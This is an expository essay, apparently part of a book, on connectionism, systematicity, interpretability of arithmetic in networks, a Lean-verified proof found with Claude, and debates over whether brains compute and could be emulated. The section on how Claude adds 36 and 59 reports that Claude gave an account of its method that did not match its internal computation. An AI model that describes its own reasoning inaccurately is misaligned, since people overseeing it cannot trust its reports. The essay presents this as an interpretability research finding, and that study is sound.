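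Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma. Connectionists could not explain systematicity with a network that lacked structured symbols, but a network that had them would only be hardware running a symbolic mind, as a chip runs a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn readily agreed that a network could implement a Turing machine.

The dilemma is much more awkward for a psychologist who wants networks to replace symbols than for someone who wants to know whether a machine can reason without hand-written rules. A network that acquired symbols through training would be a symbol system that nobody had programmed, and the critics of AI had no argument against such systems.

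### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky answered that a network can represent structure without having a separate unit for each symbol. His method stores each word and each role as a list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists together. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover gives 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Mary as the loved one gives 2.4, −1.8, 0.8 and −0.6. Adding the two lists gives the pattern for "John loves Mary":

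3, −1, 2, 1.

"Mary loves John" comes out as 2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4, so the two thoughts are distinct. None of the four numbers stands for John, but the network can still recover him. To find the lover, it combines each half of the pattern with the numbers for that role:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The method works for any words, as long as the lists for the roles are suitably different. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) cited other attempts to build structure into networks and argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionists did not use any.

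Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John is not really present in such a pattern, so he cannot cause anything. This is unconvincing, because the next layer of a network can do the sums above with its ordinary weights, making its output depend on who the lover is. They also objected, more convincingly, that someone could just as easily build a network without this arrangement, so the method shows that a network can be systematic but does not explain why people always are.

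### Learning to be systematic

Training may be part of the explanation. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught people and a network a tiny made-up language. "Dax" meant a red circle, and "dax fep" meant three red circles. Someone who learns that "zup" is a yellow circle should work out that "zup fep" means three yellow ones. People answered such questions correctly about 80 percent of the time.

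The network was an ordinary one with no built-in symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of small languages, changing the meanings of the words each time, so memorising any one language didn't help. It then did about as well as people on new languages and made some of the same mistakes, such as treating "fep" as the name of a colour. But it failed when the answers had to be longer than those in training, or when the sentences had a new kind of structure. The experiment is good evidence that a standard network can become systematic. The training was designed for that purpose, though, so we learn little from it about whether ordinary experience would be enough.

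Large language models have also had some surprising gaps. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on many pairs of celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. It could name the parent 79 percent of the time when given the celebrity, but could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time when given the parent. This is a failure to retrieve a fact from the weights rather than a plain failure of systematicity, because a model can usually reverse the statement when the text in front of it states who someone's mother is. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about which thoughts someone can have at all, so a model that can handle both sentences but retrieves only one of them is not a clear counterexample.

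### Addition by going round in circles

Tests of behaviour don't settle what happens inside a network. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked this out for one small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add numbers as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network saw 30 percent of the possible sums and quickly memorised them, but it did very badly on the rest. After thousands more rounds of training, it learned to get the unseen sums right too.

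The researchers worked out the method from the weights:

1. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, which it represents by the angle's sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles, A and B, using products such as cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.
3. It gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The score is highest, at 1, when they match.

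On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. The formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 for the cosine of the total, and the matching formula for the sine gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

One circle is not enough for 113 numbers, because neighbouring numbers are only about 3.2 degrees apart and a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998. The network uses several circles with bigger steps. If counting from 0 to 113 goes round a circle 52 times, each step is about 166 degrees and the neighbour scores −0.97. Adding up the scores from all the circles makes the right answer stand out.

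Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing wave patterns from the network. Its performance collapsed when they removed the few patterns it seemed to rely on, but stayed the same or improved slightly when they removed the others. This is much stronger evidence than a match between behaviour and a formula, which is the only evidence anyone has in the case of Dreyfus's cyclist.

Nobody had put any trigonometry into the program, and the trained network does not follow a stored instruction to add. It is more like the slide rule that Dreyfus compared with the brain, which gets its answers from the way its parts line up, but it carries out an exact method that works for sums that were not in its training data. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that modest changes to the design led to a different method of reaching the same answers, so even perfect performance does not show which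 method a network uses.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models are far harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a version of its model Claude. They built a substitute for parts of the network, with active elements that were easier to interpret. They then traced which elements contributed to an answer and tested their findings by suppressing or activating the same elements in the original model.

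When Claude adds 36 and 59, some paths through the network estimate the rough size of the answer, while others work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. The two calculations run side by side, and neither carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described a different method, the one taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately, by having to predict the right answers. The Dreyfus brothers suspected that human experts who recite beginners' rules also work in some other way. People's and programs' accounts of their own rules are therefore weak evidence of how they work.

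The last-digit paths also became active when Claude had to predict the year of a journal issue from its volume number, which amounts to adding the volume number to a starting year. So the network had learned something about addition that it could use where no plus sign appeared. This differs from having the schoolbook rule, which works for numbers of any length, whereas combining an estimate with a last digit may not.

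Researchers who studied other models disagree about how tidy the arithmetic is. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized language models represented numbers on a kind of spiral and added them partly by rotation, much like Nanda's small network. A year earlier, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules of thumb that each push the answer towards a certain range or pattern. Both may be right, since a model can use rotation for only part of the calculation. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

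### Variables in language models

Pinker and Prince's main objection was about variables, and arithmetic does not resolve it. A simple test uses patterns such as "ga ti ga", where the third syllable repeats the first. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old babies who had heard a few minutes of such patterns could tell them from "ga ti ti" patterns, even when the syllables were entirely new. Marcus argued that recognizing the pattern in new syllables requires a variable, and that the simple networks of the time could not do it.

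Large language models can. Given "blip tog blip" and "fen mas fen", then "rud lep", a good model continues with "rud". Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another, and found three groups working in sequence:

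- Heads in the early layers represent each word by its place in the pattern, so that "blip" and "fen" both become something like A, and "tog" and "mas" become B.
- Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of As and Bs, and predict that an A comes next.
- Heads in the later layers look up which word is the A in the current line, and find "rud".

To test this, the researchers copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another with a different pattern. The model's answers changed as the account predicted. Disabling the heads also made the model perform worse. The researchers found signs of the same arrangement in several families of models, though it was clearer in some than in others.

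A in this account is like Pinker and Prince's "any stem" because it can stand for a word the model has never seen in that position. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière tracked how a related ability developed. They trained a small network, of the type used in language models, to read programs containing lines such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b" and report the value of c, with other chains of letters mixed in as distractions. At first the network gave random numbers. Then it relied on a shortcut that favoured lines near the start of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chain from one letter to the next, using different parts of its internal activity much like addresses in a computer's memory.

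These mechanisms resemble symbols, but a perfect variable would work the same way whatever it stood for, and those in language models have not always done so. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that models judged logical arguments less accurately when a valid conclusion was implausible. People make the same mistake, so it does not count against the models as imitations of human thought. But a model that uses a variable in one task may not use one in the next.

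### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is a harder test than repeating a nonsense word, because it requires sustained reasoning and one false step can ruin a proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". The most striking example came a month later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

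The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It states that all of these points, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent.

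Instead of writing an ordinary paper, Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines in the language of the proof checker Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks each step. For example, if a proof uses the theorem "the square of any even number is even" to conclude that 36, the square of 6, is even, the kernel checks that substituting 6 into the theorem gives that conclusion and that the proof has established that 6 is even.

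A proof that passes a checker may still prove a slightly different statement, rely on a hidden assumption, or exploit a bug in the checker. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out these problems within a day. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and the communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's final theorem was identical to it. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

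### Who does the reasoning?

The learned network, working with a mathematician, found the proof, and Lean checked it. Lean is exactly the kind of rule-following program that symbolic AI was about, and a critic could reply that it contains all the logic. But a checker can only reject bad steps; it cannot suggest good ones. People had been able to check proofs by fixed rules for decades, and that did not give them a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

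The checker makes the network much more reliable. Suppose a network gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it completes a 1,000-step proof without an error is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker tests each step and the network retries whenever one fails, it needs only about 1,010 attempts at steps on average to get all 1,000 right. Real proofs can take more attempts, because a valid step may not bring the proof closer to its conclusion.

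Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error. This is some evidence of what happens without a proof checker, but three is a small number, and human mathematicians publish sign errors too.

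Networks and rule-following programs are also not entirely separate, because a trained network can write a complete rule-following program. One of the checkers that the Lean community used, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy human supervision. MYCIN's programmers, by contrast, had to extract rules from specialists one at a time.

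People still contributed a lot. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude. Quanta Magazine reported that two AI-assisted teams that announced results on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026 both relied heavily on a strategy two mathematicians in Madrid had developed. The proofs can also be hard to learn from. Akhil Mathew, who suggested an earlier problem that Alpöge solved with Claude, told Fortune (2026) that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Rubinstein began a readable guide to the Riemann proof with the help of several AI models. Two days after the release, it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

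A mathematical proof that is hard to explain has a shortcoming, because people want to understand why a result is true, but being hard to explain does not make it less logical.

### From "no explicit rules" to "no logic"

A system can reason logically without containing explicit rules for logic. Nobody wrote rules of inference into Claude's weights, but with Claude's help Alpöge produced millions of lines of reasoning in which every step follows from earlier ones. The critics argue that brains do not work by logic because they contain no written rules, and they treat this as a difference from computers. The conclusion does not follow for brains any more than for trained networks, and people plainly can follow an argument.

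Good reasoning also doesn't prove that a system has a logic engine inside. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly without using the method most people would have guessed, and a valid proof doesn't show how its author thought of it. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is most vulnerable here, because it holds that anything with general intelligence must turn out to be a symbol system. The variables that Yang and colleagues found seem to support the hypothesis, although they came from training rather than from a programmer. The rough estimate in Claude's addition looks more like the slide rule. Researchers have traced both kinds of mechanism in short, simple tasks, but it is still unclear which kind a model relies on more when it searches for a proof that nobody has found before.

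## Whether the brain is a computer of some other kind

A trained network may have no written rules for its task, but it still runs on a chip that everyone calls a computer. Whether the brain is a computer too depends on what the word means, and people who disagree about it are often arguing over different claims:

- The brain runs a stored program, which someone could replace with another, as on a laptop.
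- The brain is a digital computer, which works on strings of separate symbols such as 0s and 1s.
- The brain computes in some broader sense, perhaps one that no engineer has used.
- A computer can simulate the brain, meaning that a program can work out what a brain would do.

One of these claims can be true and another false. A basic pocket calculator computes, but its owner can't program it. A computer can simulate a river, but that doesn't mean the river computes anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out. The claim about simulation matters most for the prospects of thinking machines, but even it isn't essential, since a machine might think without simulating a brain.

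### Programs and memories

The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2026) argues in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* that the brain has no stored program. To program something, he says, is to change it at will to serve a goal, and nothing does this to a brain. Evolution has no goals, and it doesn't set the strengths of synapses, because the genome specifies proteins and contains no map of the brain. Synapses change through their own processes, not at the animal's will, so a cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

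McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks can compute any logical function. Brette argues that this doesn't show the brain is a computer, because a network computes such a function only if a modeller chooses the right connections. Similarly, a heap of transistors isn't a computer, even though it could compute anything if someone wired it up properly.

This argument is convincing against a literal comparison of the brain with a laptop. Brette goes too far when he adds that a person isn't programmable either. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk with pencil and paper, and a clerk who can follow one table of instructions can follow another. The argument also doesn't sharply separate brains from artificial networks, since nobody chooses a chatbot's weights one by one. Brette himself treats whether the brain computes as a separate question.

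The psychologist Robert Epstein took a more radical view in *The Empty Brain*, a 2016 essay in the magazine Aeon. He wrote that brains do not process information or store memories at all. His best-known evidence is a classroom demonstration in which a student drew a crude sketch of a dollar bill from memory, then a far more detailed one with a real bill in front of her. She had seen dollar bills many times, yet Epstein concluded that she had no copy of one in her brain.

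The demonstration is good evidence that memory does not work like a file of photographs. But the sketch was still recognizably a dollar bill, so her brain must have kept some information about dollar bills. Epstein accepts that experience changes the brain in an orderly way, so the dispute is partly about the word "store". Karpathy's name generator can likewise produce names even though its weights contain no readable list of them.

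Epstein's other main example is a baseball player catching a high ball. The player can run so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line against the background, without estimating its speed or calculating where it will land. Epstein describes this as free of computations and algorithms. It does avoid a difficult calculation, but a robot could use this method with a short program that checks how the ball seems to be moving and adjusts the robot's course. So whether the player computes anything depends on what counts as computing.

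### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a similar case to develop a general alternative to the view that the brain is a computer. The problem is to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed while its load changes. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post about van Gelder's argument, contrasts two solutions. In one, a computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and start again.

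James Watt's eighteenth-century governor has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens.

If the arms are light and have length l, they settle at an angle θ from the spindle where

cos θ = g / (l·ω²).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms half a metre long hang at about 60 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute. If a heavier load slows it to 54 turns, they drop towards 52 degrees and let in more steam. The extra steam speeds up the engine, which raises the arms again, so the arms and the engine constantly affect each other. Van Gelder thought differential equations describe this better than any algorithm could.

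He proposed that minds are more like the governor than like a program. His slogan in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) was "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", meaning systems whose states change over time according to a law. He presented this as a hypothesis that research could confirm or refute. He and Robert Port wanted the system to include the body and its surroundings as well as the brain.

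Van Gelder denied that anything in the governor represents the engine's speed. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, disagreed, because the valve responds to the speed through the angle of the arms, so the angle stands in for the speed. Chater and Hahn (1998), in *What is the dynamical hypothesis?*, made a more basic objection. They argued that the features Van Gelder used to define a dynamical system also fit Turing machines, and that if he narrowed the definition, his hypothesis would no longer tell us enough about the mind to be interesting.

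The leaky neuron is also a dynamical system, and an ordinary program simulated it in steps of one millisecond. A digital controller that checks an engine's speed hundreds of times a second can also do the governor's job. Van Gelder may be right that dynamical equations explain the brain better than flow charts do. That would change how psychologists ought to study thinking, but it would not prevent a computer that was fast enough to keep up from thinking.

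### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle doubted that "the brain computes" states a fact about the brain at all. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) separates the title's question from two others that he thinks have obvious answers. He thinks a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He also thinks the mind is not a program, because a program only manipulates symbols, and manipulating symbols does not give them meaning.

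His argument about the brain starts from how little the definition of a computer requires. A laptop contains voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. Water pipes, cogs or, as one cognitive scientist suggested, trained pigeons could be used instead. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has a physical job to do. A computer seems to need only someone to treat its physical states as symbols. But in that case, Searle argues, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Calling the brain a computer would then explain nothing, because everything would be one.

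Most replies add conditions to the definition. A rock in the morning sun might warm from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If someone labels 10 and 12 as "0" and 11 and 13 as "1", the rock appears to produce 0101, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. But the sun causes each change, not the rock's previous temperature, and in the evening the same rock would cool down. The circuit would switch to 1 whenever anyone set it to 0. Philosophers such as David Chalmers therefore require each physical state to cause the next in the way the program specifies, including in situations that never arise. The wall doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in it corresponds to WordStar showing a different letter when someone presses a different key.

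Searle expected this reply. He thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but that someone would still have to interpret the physical states as symbols. He has a point. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, but OR if high means 0. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* (2025) uses addition and multiplication to make a related argument against Chalmers. A slide rule adds two lengths, but whether it adds or multiplies two numbers by doing so depends on how its maker marked the scale.

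None of this limits what a machine can do, since the circuit behaves the same way whatever anyone calls it. Some processes produce an answer, and simulating them produces a real answer, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. For example, a simulated chess player makes real chess moves. Searle's doubts were about whether a program understands anything, and he could keep them even if it performed perfectly.

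### Neither digital nor analogue

Another way to exclude rocks and walls is to consider what the parts of a system are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under the mechanistic account a system computes if it has the function of transforming signals by a rule that depends on patterns in the signals instead of the material that carries them. A nervous system plausibly has this function, but a wall does not. Under this account, a calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has made a mistake, whereas an account based only on causes would have to treat it as correctly computing something else.

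*Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (Piccinini and Bahar, 2013) defends the claim that brains compute in this broad sense, and argues that they are neither digital nor analogue computers. Digital computation needs strings of separate symbols whose order matters, as it does in 36 and 63. Analogue computation needs signals that vary continuously, such as the voltages in an electronic analogue computer. A train of spikes resembles a digital signal because it consists of separate events, but its rate can also vary by degrees. *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (Piccinini, 2021) adds that the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals. Nothing in the signal corresponds to the order of digits in a number.

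A brain that worked only with smooth changes would also have trouble making decisions. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that a rule such as "if x is above zero, do this; otherwise do that" requires a sudden switch, which strictly continuous equations do not allow. A neuron's firing threshold provides something close to such a switch.

Piccinini later wrote in *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* that he knew of no refutation of the argument and that informed writers more or less agreed with it. He isn't a neutral judge of its reception, but the description of spikes is sound. The mathematics of digital computers may therefore be a poor guide to how the brain works. This doesn't mean that the brain can solve problems that digital computers can't. Networks of the kinds that have practical uses can't compute anything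 that a Turing machine can't, even if their inner workings are continuous.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Searle, van Gelder and Piccinini all allow that a computer might match what people do, but the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel proves that no machine can equal the human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

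Gödel's theorem is about systems of axioms and mechanical rules that are strong enough for basic arithmetic. For any such system he showed how to build a statement, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So if it is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas's argument then runs roughly as follows:

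1. Suppose that some machine can prove everything a human mathematician can.
2. The machine works by fixed rules, so it has a G that it cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The usual objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the machine's rules are consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent. But by assumption the rules are complicated enough to match everything the mathematician can prove, so nobody could check their consistency by looking at them. People also contradict themselves fairly often, so rules that match a person's reasoning may not be consistent.

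C. H. Whiteley showed the weakness in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than he is. Turing had already noted in 1950 that the theorem limits each particular machine, and that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

Penrose also suggested how a brain might escape them. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that quantum effects in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells, draw on undiscovered physics that no algorithm could reproduce. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would break down within about 10^−13 seconds, whereas a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated much longer times. But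 even a long-lived quantum state would not let a brain do what no algorithm can, because the known laws of quantum physics are computable. The proposal also needs the undiscovered physics, and no experiment has found any sign of that in neurons.

### Biological computationalism

A more recent objection accepts that brains compute but denies that anyone can separate the computation from the tissue. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their view biological computationalism. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, describes three features that set biological computation apart:

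- It is hybrid. Separate events such as spikes arise from continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and alter those changes in turn.
- It has no clean levels. An engineer can move a program from one chip to another, but in a brain, ion channels, dendrites and whole circuits shape one another, so a change to the tissue also changes the computation.
- It depends on energy. A brain has little to spare, and this affects how it learns and what it can represent.

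Milinkovic says that "the algorithm is the substrate". He thinks a non-living machine made of other materials might have a mind if it had the same kind of organisation as a living brain, but he suspects that making digital AI larger won't be enough.

"Enough" here means enough for consciousness, or for a mind like ours. Milinkovic explicitly allows that digital systems can become more capable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) argues that even the link to consciousness needs more support, because Milinkovic and Aru do not fully establish why these features should be part of consciousness rather than just the way biology happens to produce it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, but find that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap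 with what general intelligence requires.

The most useful reply is Klatzmann and Doerig's *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), which distinguishes two views about why biology matters. On one view, only living tissue can be conscious, even if a machine could process information in exactly the same way. Such a machine would behave just as a person does, so no experiment could test this view, and the view implies no limit on what machines can do.

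On the other view, biology can process information in ways that no machine can, which would also affect what machines are able to do. Supporters of this view have to show that the same feature is unique to biology and that it matters, and Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody has done this yet. For example, people use biological machinery to add whole numbers, but addition doesn't require it, since calculators can add too.

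The same demand applies to thinking, and it is easier to test there because anyone can check whether a machine solves a problem. AI systems on ordinary digital chips already translate, write programs and prove theorems, so none of those tasks requires Milinkovic's three features. A critic could still name another ability that requires them.

Because the brain lacks clean levels, a simulation of it may have to include low-level details. If a neuron fires differently when its fuel runs low, for example, a simulation that leaves out fuel will go wrong, and the programmer has to add it. Enough discoveries like this could make a simulation require an enormous amount of computation, but a program could represent every such quantity found so far.

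### How much precision a brain can use

A neuron's voltage is continuous, meaning it can take any value in its range, while a computer has to round it to a limited number of digits. The rounding matters only if the brain uses the digits that the computer drops.

From rest to the peak of a spike, the voltage ranges over roughly 100 millivolts. Suppose that random noise shifts it by about 1 millivolt. Whatever responds to the voltage then cannot reliably detect much smaller differences, so it can distinguish about 100 levels. The number of binary digits, or bits, needed to label 100 levels is

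log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6,

which is less than 7. A program that stores the voltage in 24 bits divides the same range into nearly 17 million steps, each more than 100,000 times smaller than the noise.

The 1 millivolt figure is illustrative, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the noise were ten times smaller, the voltage would need about 10 bits. A brain can also average over 10,000 neurons with independent noise, which reduces the noise by a factor of 100, the square root of 10,000, so the average needs about 13 bits. A spike timed with the barn owl's precision of 10 millionths of a second could arrive at 10,000 distinguishable times within 100 milliseconds, which also takes about 13 bits. A brain has a huge number of such quantities, so a simulation needs a lot of memory, but each quantity needs only a limited number of digits.

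Some of the "noise" may be a signal that nobody has learned to read. But heat alone jostles charged atoms at random, and any random noise limits useful precision.

The theory of analogue computers supports the same conclusion. In a chapter of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), Olivier Bournez explains that analogue machines and Turing machines can compute exactly the same things if both may take longer to give a more accurate answer. An imaginary machine that handled exact real numbers could do more. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet some number has a binary expansion whose first digit gives the right answer for the first program, whose second digit gives it for the second program, and so on. A machine that could read any digit of a voltage with exactly that value would solve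 the problem.

However, nobody knows how to set or measure a voltage with unlimited precision. Bournez adds that the extra power disappears once the machine has to tolerate even arbitrarily small disturbances. Neurons have to tolerate much larger disturbances.

An analogue device could still be quicker or use less energy at some tasks, which is why engineers build analogue chips.

### What chaos changes

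In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change how the system behaves. Feng and Du list chaos as one of the brain's useful irregularities, and some critics of computer models argue that it makes rounding errors grow until the models fail.

Suppose a simulated voltage starts with an error of one millionth of a millivolt, and the error doubles at each step. After 20 steps it reaches about 1 millivolt, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Ten more bits of precision would make the initial error about a thousand times smaller, but would delay this by only ten steps. If brains are chaotic in this way, no digital computer can follow the exact path of a particular brain for long.

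The brain would not repeat that path either, because random noise of 1 millivolt would alter its course long before a rounding error one-millionth that size had any effect. A difference smaller than the noise can affect what happens next, but the brain cannot use it to carry information.

Klatzmann and Doerig compare this with climate science. Small errors ruin a detailed weather forecast within weeks, but a climate model can still reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. This is possible because a chaotic system keeps to a limited set of patterns, called an attractor, and a simulation can have the right attractor even when it gets next month's weather wrong.

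Thinking differs from climate in that someone working out a sum needs a particular answer, not a typical one. But a person who adds 36 and 59 on ten different days will nearly always get 95, although the noise in the brain is different every time. Whatever produces the answer must therefore withstand small disturbances, which makes chaos less of a worry. Chaos is more likely to affect choices that could go either way, such as which of two equally good words comes to mind. A simulation might produce the other word, but its sentence would be no worse.

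This sets a reasonable standard for whole-brain emulation too. An emulation could say the kind of things the original person says, with the same knowledge and habits, even though it could not predict that person's exact words next week.

### What would make simulation impossible

Simulation would fail in principle only if thinking depended on some physical process that no program could approximate well enough, even with unlimited time and memory. Several familiar suggestions do not meet this condition.

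No algorithm can generate a truly random sequence, but randomness adds no new ability to compute, because a random process cannot give the right answer to a problem that someone chooses. If a simulation needs real randomness, engineers can connect the computer to a radioactive source. A quantum computer can do some calculations much faster than an ordinary one, but a Turing machine could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can. If neurons relied on large-scale quantum effects, ordinary computers might be too slow to simulate them in practice.

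The critic needs uncomputable physics of the sort Penrose has in mind, in a form that neurons can use. The process would help solve problems only if it reliably gave results that the rest of the brain could read. Physicists and computer scientists have designed imaginary machines that can compute things Turing's cannot, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has shown that a working one could be built. One design needs unlimited precision, and another has a computer travel forever near a huge rotating black hole while its user waits for the answer. Given such requirements, it would be strange if warm, noisy cells computed things that Turing's machines cannot, though no one has proved that they don't.

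If researchers found such a process in neurons, they would still have to work out which abilities depend on it. Even if no such process exists, a simulation might need far more computing power and knowledge of the brain than anyone has.

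## Copying a brain in software

Even if a computer could simulate a brain in principle, anyone attempting whole-brain emulation would first have to find out what is in the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail.

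Their example is a large language model that has learned from someone's diary. It might write convincing new entries, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

### From tissue to a running model

An emulation project would go through roughly these steps:

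1. Researchers record activity in the living brain, with electrodes or with proteins that make neurons glow when they are active.
2. After the animal's death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of millionths of a millimetre thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People check the result, which is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.
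4. Modellers give each neuron and synapse its properties, such as how easily the neuron fires and whether the synapse excites or inhibits.
5. A computer runs the model, ideally with a simulated body and surroundings.
6. Researchers compare the model with the animal. They look at its behaviour, at recordings they did not use to build the model, and at what happens when they silence particular neurons in both.

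Checking the map has been the slowest part of step 3. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together. Max Schons, a doctor who led the 2025 report, estimates that correcting one neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes in a fly and 40 hours or more in a mouse (*Building Brains on a Computer*).

### Markram's ten years

The best-known promise of an artificial brain came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2005. In 2009 he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years".

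In the same year, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation with about as many neurons as a cat's brain. Markram accused Modha of "mass deception". He thought Modha's neurons and synapses were too simple to count as a simulation, and that the result was not close to an ant's brain in complexity. His own model simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail.

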